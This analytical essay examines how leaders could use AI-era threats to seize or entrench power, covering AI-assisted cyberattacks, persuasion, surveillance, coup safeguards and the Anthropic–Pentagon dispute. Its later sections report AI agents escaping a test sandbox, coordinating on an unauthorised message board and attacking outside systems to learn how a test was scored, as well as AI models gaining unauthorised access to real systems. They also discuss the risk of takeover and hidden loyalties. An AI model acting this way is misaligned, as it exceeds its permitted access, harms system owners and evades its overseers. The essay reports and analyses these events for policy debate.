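A cyberattack may suit a leader better than a bombing, because it leaves no ruins to inspect and much of the evidence is secret. Investigators compare the attackers' code, the computers they worked from, their choice of targets and their working hours with those of known groups. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages, but the public usually sees only their conclusion.

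Attackers can plant false clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The software contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky soon showed that some of these traces were forged. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

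AI can help attackers imitate another group's habits, and it can help investigators compare an attack with thousands of earlier ones. Nobody yet knows which side gains more. AI also reduces the number of people an attack requires. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in an attempt to break into about thirty organisations. In July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had themselves gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, so investigators may now also have to consider whether anyone ordered an attack.

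Fewer accomplices would mean fewer confessions like those about Mukden and Gleiwitz. An AI system may leave detailed logs of its actions, which could be better evidence than a plotter's memory 25 years later. But the logs would help only if someone outside the plot could obtain them before the plotters deleted them.

A leader can exploit a real cyberattack instead of staging one. Criminals attack hospitals and power companies all the time, and a government could blame a foreign state for one of these attacks without good evidence. The United States already has a national emergency in place over foreign cyberattacks, which President Obama declared in April 2015 and his successors kept renewing. It mainly allows sanctions and does not let the government detain citizens or postpone elections.

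### Persuasion

In a December 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues to measure how well AI can change political opinions. The version they had tuned hardest for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

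In a *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested chatbot conversations about candidates in real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points.

These are large effects for a single conversation. By comparison, the average rally after terrorist attacks in Godefroidt's review was equivalent to about 5 points, although the studies measured different things. But participants in the chatbot experiments had agreed to take part and mostly heard one side. A voter who distrusts the government may not spend ten minutes talking to its chatbot. Opponents can build chatbots too, and in the American experiment both candidates' chatbots worked. Forethought's scenario therefore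 depends on one party having far better AI than the others, because otherwise much of the effect should cancel out.

Neither study tried to convince people that a fabricated attack was real. AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a chatbot, and their belief in it fell by about 20% on average. The drop lasted at least two months. An AI assistant would save Glaeser's voters much of the work of checking a frightening story, if they trust it and the leader doesn't control its answers.

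### Surveillance and enforcement

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Collecting information is much easier now, but until recently someone still had to read it. A government that wanted to review the messages, movements and contacts of 50 million adults once a month would need more than 300,000 full-time analysts, at an hour per person. If an AI system can do each review for 10 cents, the total cost is $5 million a month. Even if the system wrongly flagged only one person in a thousand, it would wrongly flag 50,000 people every month, although a government that wants to intimidate people might not mind.

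Some AI surveillance already exists. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive points out that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argues that each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can assemble many of them into a picture of anyone's life. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The administration said it was looking for supporters of Hamas and other terrorist groups.

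The shortage of staff also limits how governments enforce laws. Most countries have more rules on tax, planning and campaign finance than their officials could apply to everyone. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let a leader check every opponent for violations while leaving supporters alone. Each prosecution might be sound, so a court reviewing one alone would see nothing wrong. Outsiders could use the same systems to expose this bias by comparing thousands of cases, if they could get the data.

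Armed force is further from automation. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude, and says armies in Ukraine use partially autonomous weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that humans still make the final decisions. No army has replaced enough soldiers with robots for one person to use the robots to seize a country. But Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units stayed out of it, so a leader wouldn't have to wait for full automation.

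### Permanence

Past rulers who kept wartime powers still depended on generals, tax officials and workers, who could desert them later. Forethought argues that after an AI-enabled coup, a ruler could replace these people with AI. Taxes on AI companies might also make the government less dependent on its citizens, as oil revenue does in some countries, and so weaken the bargaining power Tilly described.

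This is the most speculative part of the argument. It depends on reliable AI, enough robots to keep an economy going, and rival states that can't or won't intervene. A ruler would also have to trust the system completely, because if it turned out to have goals other than his, he would already have dismissed everyone who could have helped him against it.

| Step | In use by late 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
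| Fabricated evidence | Convincing fake video that one person can make | Forgeries that independent experts can't detect |
| Cyberattacks | AI that does most of the work of an intrusion | A staged attack on a leader's own country without human accomplices |
| Persuasion | Chatbots that shift opinions by several points in experiments | Landslides won with AI that only one party has |
| Surveillance | AI review of social media and purchased data | A continuous profile of every citizen |
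| Enforcement | AI for intelligence and planning, partially autonomous weapons | AI that replaces soldiers, police and officials |
| Permanence | No example | A ruler who can do without allies |

### The head of government's advantage

Some writers on AI risk think this debate pays too much attention to secret armies and rogue companies. They think the US president and China's general secretary have by far the easiest route to lasting control, because these leaders already command the army, the police and the intelligence agencies. A company that built its own army would alarm the government long before that army was ready. The company would do better to win over or manipulate the president, and so would an AI system with goals of its own.

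On this argument, a rapid transition to very powerful AI is an emergency. The government would have to decide quickly, with poor information, about a technology that might threaten the state. Those decisions naturally fall to the executive, and most officials would want to help. At first, the leader might not need to break the law or even have a plan. Each step could be ambiguous enough that doing nothing would be the safest choice for everyone else.

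The transition to advanced AI could also change what a leader wants. Presidents usually restrain themselves partly because they or their party will one day be in opposition. That matters less to a president who thinks the next two years will settle who holds power for good. If handing over power seems dangerous for the country or for the president personally, an elected leader's position starts to resemble that of the dictators in Goemans's data, who fight because they can't leave office safely.

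The argument holds even if the danger is real and the president is sincere. This could then be a case of an exploited threat rather than a manufactured one, or simply of a reasonable response that turns out to be irreversible.

### The record of stable democracies

Rich, long-established democracies almost never suffer coups, but their record is weak evidence that the risk will stay low during an AI transition. If 25 of them have each gone 76 years without a coup, they have 1,900 years of experience in total. If every year were an independent test, we could be 95% confident that each country's risk was below about 0.16% a year. But these countries share alliances, technology and political ideas, and none of them has been through an AI transition. If their record is equivalent to only 100 independent tests, the upper limit rises to 3% a year, or 26% over a decade. The actual risk could be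 well below these limits.

Counts of coups also leave out leaders who remove the checks on their power by mostly legal means, as Hitler did in 1933 and Vladimir Putin did more slowly. The defeats of Viktor Orbán and Yoon Suk Yeol give some reassurance about such leaders too. But both men depended on people who could vote against them or carry out their orders slowly, so their defeats are weaker evidence about a government that has automated those people's work.

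Speed is a more serious problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a scenario in which the last century's inventions arrive ten times faster while people think and meet at their usual pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours instead of 13 days. American judges took 16 months to rule on the Los Angeles troop deployment, and with technology advancing ten times faster, that period would bring as much technological change as 13 years do now.

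But legislatures can act faster than courts, as South Korea's did, and Ackerman's rule of escalating majorities doesn't depend on a lawsuit. An emergency law for a period of rapid change could use the same rule with much shorter deadlines.

AI can also help the people who check a leader's power. Investigators could search millions of messages for the few that reveal a plan. Legislative staff could compare everything a minister has said about a threat with the intelligence the minister had read. A small court could get expert help with technical evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building such tools early, so that people already trust them when a crisis comes.

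Investigators can't analyse records that the government refuses to hand over, however good their AI is. The executive also controls most classified information and may get the best models first. AI is therefore likely to help courts and legislatures most where they already have a right to see the evidence, as South Korea's prosecutors did, and least where they already defer to the executive.

### Safeguards and their costs

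Forethought's main proposals, each of which has drawbacks, are to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, to divide control of military systems, to buy from several suppliers, and to share access to the best AI.

**Refusal.** A rule that AI must obey the law may be hard to apply when it matters most, such as in a disputed election, because officials may disagree about what the law is. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. A system that refuses whenever it is unsure would be useless in a real emergency and give leaders a good excuse to replace it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. If they filled all 20 posts in the earlier example, there would be one decision instead of 20, so a model with a 10% chance of refusing would give the leader a 90% chance of success. But a model that refused illegal orders 99% of the time would be a much better check than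 20 frightened officials.

A country could divide control of its autonomous weapons by having different officers each command a small group, or by requiring several officials to approve the use of large groups, perhaps with a judge able to veto an unlawful order. This makes it harder for one person to turn the army on the country. It also slows the response to a missile attack, and a determined president may be able to appoint loyal people to all the posts. Forethought tentatively suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and adding off-switches that humans control, though an enemy would then have a reason to attack the switches.

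A government could buy AI from several suppliers, so that if one company's systems had a hidden loyalty, another's might be able to stop them. This costs more, and it protects nobody if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to design their products. Competition also lets the government choose the supplier that objects least.

**Shared access.** An opposition party is harder to outmanoeuvre if its AI is as good as the leader's. But the most dangerous capabilities can't go to everyone, because terrorists and hostile states would get them too. Forethought would share AI for political strategy widely, give hacking tools first to people who protect important systems, and have several branches of government oversee weapons research. Stix and colleagues propose graded access inside AI companies, separate bodies to oversee it, and sharing more information with selected government agencies.

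A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that most people who might seize power would try only if a chance appeared, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. That seems plausible for a company executive who happens to gain an advantage, but it is less reassuring about a president who has already decided to take power and can use a war to justify it.

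### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI supplier can keep limits on how a government uses its product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

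#### What each side wanted

The Department said that elected leaders and their appointees, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said the company's leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time to request an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) sides with the Department, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations.

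Anthropic said it accepted that the government makes military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei argued that where mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI, and that today's systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment that professional soldiers do. That last argument is close to Forethought's point that people act as a check.

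Both sides raised a real problem about unaccountable power. If a government gets whatever it calls lawful, its own lawyers are the main limit on it until a court rules. But nobody elected Amodei, and Forethought lists the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

#### From negotiation to national security threat

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" that was endangering troops, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation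 and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The only justification on record was a four-page memo, which suggested that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic could not reach a model once the Department was using it, and the government had largely abandoned the memo's claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

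According to these findings, the government inflated a threat and cast a critic as an enemy. But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at one agency, and the Department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority held that this statute, unlike the one in the California case, did not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

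The two courts also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the ruling and notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the one for national security customers.

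#### The war as a reason to defer

The war with Iran influenced the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the Department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". In September, the court excused the Department's failure to give Anthropic a hearing first because the war had started.

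The president chose when to start the war, and judges then treated it as a reason to trust his administration's judgment about Anthropic, a supplier. There is no sign that the war had anything to do with Anthropic, but a leader could benefit from this kind of deference without planning to.

#### What the dispute means for safeguards

Anthropic's restrictions were promises in a contract. The company could not see how the Department used Claude or prevent violations. Forethought had hoped that restrictions in contracts would be hard to remove, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, but a government can switch suppliers instead. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many others and that none had raised such concerns. One company's refusal can slow a government down and draw public attention, but it protects citizens only if competitors refuse as well or the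 law forbids the use.

Limits built into the model would be harder to ignore than a contract, but the Washington ruling may discourage companies from adding them. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations. Any model that can refuse to help with a coup can also refuse an order its commander thinks is lawful. If that makes a supplier a security risk, companies that want military contracts have a strong reason not to build in such refusals.

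Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it. The California ruling still blocks the broader measures, but the Department may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Michael said on 20 November that the company was still a risk and that the Department wasn't using Claude for "war activities", although the military had used it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

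Neither court was deciding whether the government may use AI to watch the whole population or to kill without a human decision. Congress could settle that question for every supplier, and elected legislators would then set the limits, instead of a company setting them through its terms of service.

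## Rival states and dangerous AI as reasons to centralise control

American politicians and executives already warn of two dangers that a president could use to justify putting the country's AI under one authority. China might build the most powerful AI first, and AI might become too dangerous to leave to private companies. Both warnings contain a good deal of truth, so it matters more whether someone has exaggerated them, or used them to get powers they don't justify, than whether someone made them up.

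### The race with China

China is a serious competitor in AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The US government has been trying to protect that lead since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

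On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one of several. If the official is right, Chinese companies depend on American models more than their results suggest. That would make the threat look smaller in one respect, but it would also strengthen the case for better security.

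A much bigger claim is that China's government is trying to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, so that it can dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes this in his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He objects to this account of China's intentions, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that a leading country could one day turn its lead into a lasting global advantage.

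Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives evidence that China has no large state project to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither and is about spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which such a project would need.

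This is good evidence that China isn't openly racing, but weaker evidence about what its leaders want. China could have secret projects, and a country short of advanced chips might spend modestly even if its leaders were ambitious. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and the head of Alibaba calls it the company's primary objective.

Some of the Americans who promoted the idea of an AI race with China stood to gain from it. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024 opponents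 of a California bill to require safety tests said it would let China take the lead. None of this shows that they were insincere, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn of a race believe in it.

So far, politicians have used the AI race more to free companies from rules than to give a president new powers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how arms-race language led American politicians of both parties to treat domestic rules as a handicap. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up military purchases and discourage state AI laws. The last of these does centralise control, because it leaves the federal government as the only one that could set limits. A congressional commission had gone further in 2024, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

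The US government hasn't always acted as if the country's survival depended on winning the AI race. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, defended such sales by arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips. This policy makes sense as a way to win a market, but it is strange for a government that believes the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the others.

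### The missile gap

Americans have exaggerated a rival's technology before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, US intelligence agencies raised their forecasts of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would soon have. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the higher forecasts by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

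| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| US forecast of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| The same forecast, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later evidence of the number ready for use in 1961 | About 4 |

The supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union didn't benefit President Dwight Eisenhower. He doubted that it existed and tried to play it down, but he couldn't say why without revealing secret spy flights over Soviet territory. A leader's wish to stay in office therefore can't explain this threat. John F. Kennedy, the other party's candidate, made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. The air force, whose estimates were higher than those of the army and navy, wanted more missiles, and manufacturers wanted to sell them. Khrushchev also gained, because the exaggeration made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was.

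Photographs from American spy satellites corrected the mistake. The first film came back in August 1960, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to a few dozen Soviet launchers at most. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that February that there was no missile gap, but the White House disowned the remark. The United States kept spending on missiles after the correction and had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in intercontinental missiles.

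Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying over China to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. They also fear that talk of a race will push China into one. Both points fit the missile gap well, but the comparison between the missile gap and AI has limits.

In 1960 many Americans believed they were behind in missiles, whereas today the United States leads in AI and its politicians warn that it could lose the lead. Anyone can test a Chinese model once its maker releases it, so the public can check the present gap far better than it could check the number of Soviet missiles. The future gap is harder to judge, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm or an unreleased model. A small lead in AI might also grow quickly if the AI can do research on its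 own successor, whereas a missile force grows only when somebody builds more missiles. A government that waits for proof as clear as the satellite film might get it too late.

### Winning the race and losing democracy

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that even if the race to superintelligence is real, the United States should not take part. They accept racing supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

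A rival that expects to be at America's mercy has reason to attack before the project is finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat every army would also be a catastrophe for its makers. Even if neither happened, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of their own country as over China, which would make an AI-enabled coup far easier. A race makes a coup more likely because it requires them to build the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

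Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks sensible. In it, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would therefore race. But the example leaves out the risk to democracy, which they raise themselves. Suppose there is also a 15% chance, a figure invented here for illustration, that whoever controls the finished system seizes power at home, and that this is equally bad. The risk from racing becomes 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk from holding back.

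The usual reply is that someone will lead in AI, so it must be democracies. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety. On this view, if China won, no independent court or free election would limit its power, so an American project with imperfect checks would be better than a Chinese one with none.

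That comparison is fair, but it supports keeping the checks while leading, and a president could easily use it to justify suspending them. It also assumes that China would not respond as it fell behind, and that an American government would use its lead to improve safety. Katzke and Futerman oppose a crash programme for superintelligence, not a general lead in technology, so someone could accept their argument and still support chip controls and better security at AI companies.

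#### How much trust an agreement needs

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could agree to hold back. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their table gives 2 to the country that holds back and 0 to the one that races. That would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, so they presumably meant to give the 2 to the country that races and the 0 to the one that holds back.

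With that correction, a country that holds back gets 10*p* on average, where *p* is the chance that its rival is also holding back. A country that races gets 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better once *p* passes about 11%, so even far from perfect inspections could be enough.

This result depends on how bad it is to come second. If coming second is scored at −20 instead of 0, the country needs to be 72% confident that its rival will show restraint. Exaggerating the threat could do the most damage here, because a leader who persuades the public that second place means destruction makes an agreement much harder to reach, even if the rival has not changed. But if second place really does mean destruction, it is prudent to demand 72% confidence.

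Restraint is also easier to propose than to verify, although there has been some progress. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Evidence that AI itself is dangerous

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

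Other cases came to light later. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use.

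These events show a real danger, which is that AI agents sometimes break rules and attack computers that nobody asked them to attack. The events are hard to explain as a scare campaign, because they embarrassed the companies that disclosed them and outsiders owned the systems that the agents entered. California also sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of how bad things could get. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, if it behaved as badly, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by someone whose company sells AI and benefits commercially from a reputation for safety, but it is specific enough for people to check by September 2027.

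People with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success also take the danger seriously. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would go against the interests of Anthropic, which is trying to build very powerful AI.

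### What Amodei proposed

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI, the point that the most capable models have reached. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and publish serious incidents.
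- A government agency, or testers it approves, would examine the models. The authorities could block the training, use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
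- More capable models would have to meet stricter safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop a model that failed to meet them.

States could pass stricter laws in many areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their negligence. Amodei rejected a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He uses AI's own risks to argue for new rules and the rivalry with China to argue against going further.

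The waiting period shows how these aims conflict. If a company built two much stronger models a year and waited 90 days after each, it would spend about six months of the year unable to use its newest model to improve the next. That is the low end of the lead over China that Amodei describes. The company would lose less than six months of progress, because its researchers could keep working with older models, but a Chinese company outside any agreement would face no such delay.

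### The charge that the danger is a pretext

Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's risks to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He said in May 2025 that a superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but that people were hyping such concerns to a level for which there was "simply no evidence" (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He said this more than a year before the Hugging Face attack.

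He objects to the November plan on the grounds that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). As a hypothetical example, rules that cost $100 million a year would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, and 20% to those of one that spends $500 million.

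Amodei's plan covers only frontier AI, so it would exempt most small companies. But a newcomer would become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators might also extend the rules to smaller models, since many safety advocates worry about those that anyone can download and alter. The plan could therefore protect the leading companies even if Amodei doesn't intend it to. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same complaint, while allowing that he may have some benevolent intentions.

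In September Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they didn't, their warnings were just another bid for regulatory capture (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). His argument resembles Tilly's account of a protection racket, since a company that warns of a danger it is creating looks like a racketeer if it could stop creating it.

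Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is some evidence in its favour under Sacks's own test. The delay isn't conclusive because, as Sacks pointed out, a company that could be sued for the damage its models do also has commercial reasons for caution. The test also assumes that two companies control the pace. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and mid-November, so a company that slows down alone may mostly let a competitor take its place. A law would solve that problem, at least among American companies.

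Sacks himself is an investor in three AI developers, xAI, Meta and Amazon, according to Transformer. He also argues against testing models before release, saying that China would then win the race. Nearly everyone in this debate can be accused of self-interest, and such accusations can't settle whether the danger is real.

Other critics fear the industry more than the regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between AI companies is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A critic who worries about AI's dangers calls Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi. If the critic is right, the plan could falsely reassure the public while leaving the leading companies in place.

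#### Power without a law

Sacks also predicts that a federal department with the power to approve models would become a tool of surveillance and censorship. None of Amodei's five principles concerns what people may say, but an agency that can block a product has influence over the company that makes it, and a later government might use that influence for other purposes. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic shows how quickly officials can turn a dispute with a supplier into a national security issue.

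Yet the executive has intervened even without a law. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at hacking. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* accepts that the concern may have been reasonable, but notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no stated threshold for doing so. Anthropic could have refused, but it would have risked worse relations with the government.

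The Commerce Department went further on 12 June, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Sacks defended the administration's position the next day.

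No public evidence shows that officials invented the concern about these models. If the concern was sound, officials at most exploited a real threat, and may just have responded to it clumsily. But this is the clearest case so far of AI's dangers giving an executive discretionary power over a company. A good law could reduce that power by requiring officials to publish a standard, give reasons and answer to a court.

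### Questions to ask before granting the power

Claims of danger should be verified by someone with access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. The AI evaluator METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei. This is a good reason to have several evaluators with different funders, though it doesn't make METR's findings wrong. Government testers have the opposite problem, since their superiors may gain power from an alarming result. For claims about China, analysts should say in advance what they would expect to see if it were racing to build advanced AI, such as the government pooling computing power, and what would change their minds.

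A warning deserves more suspicion when the person giving it would also run the response. The proposals before Congress differ on this. Freedom Bunker describes one bill that would let the homeland security secretary order an AI product slowed or shut down. Senators of both parties were negotiating another that would let the government block unsafe models but let companies challenge the decision in federal court. A president's opponents would be safer under the second, though courts would add little protection if they deferred whenever officials mentioned national security.

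It is hard to say when powers justified by a race for superintelligence or by dangerous AI should end, because the race has no obvious finishing line and nobody can declare AI permanently safe. Amodei's five principles don't include an expiry date, although each waiting period ends automatically unless the agency extends it. Legislators could also put a time limit on any order that blocks a model, as Ackerman's rule would on emergencies. They could make the whole law expire after a few years, when they would know how many of the forecasts had come true.

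**Would a less centralised response be enough?** Better security against theft protects an American lead without putting every AI project under one official. Mandatory incident reports, liability for damage and evaluators inside companies all address rogue agents without giving a president the best models. These measures may be too weak for a system that can copy itself across the internet within hours, and in that case someone needs the authority to shut it down immediately. But that authority is much narrower than the power to own and direct all other AI systems, and a government that asks for the broader power should have to explain why being able to shut down dangerous systems isn't enough.
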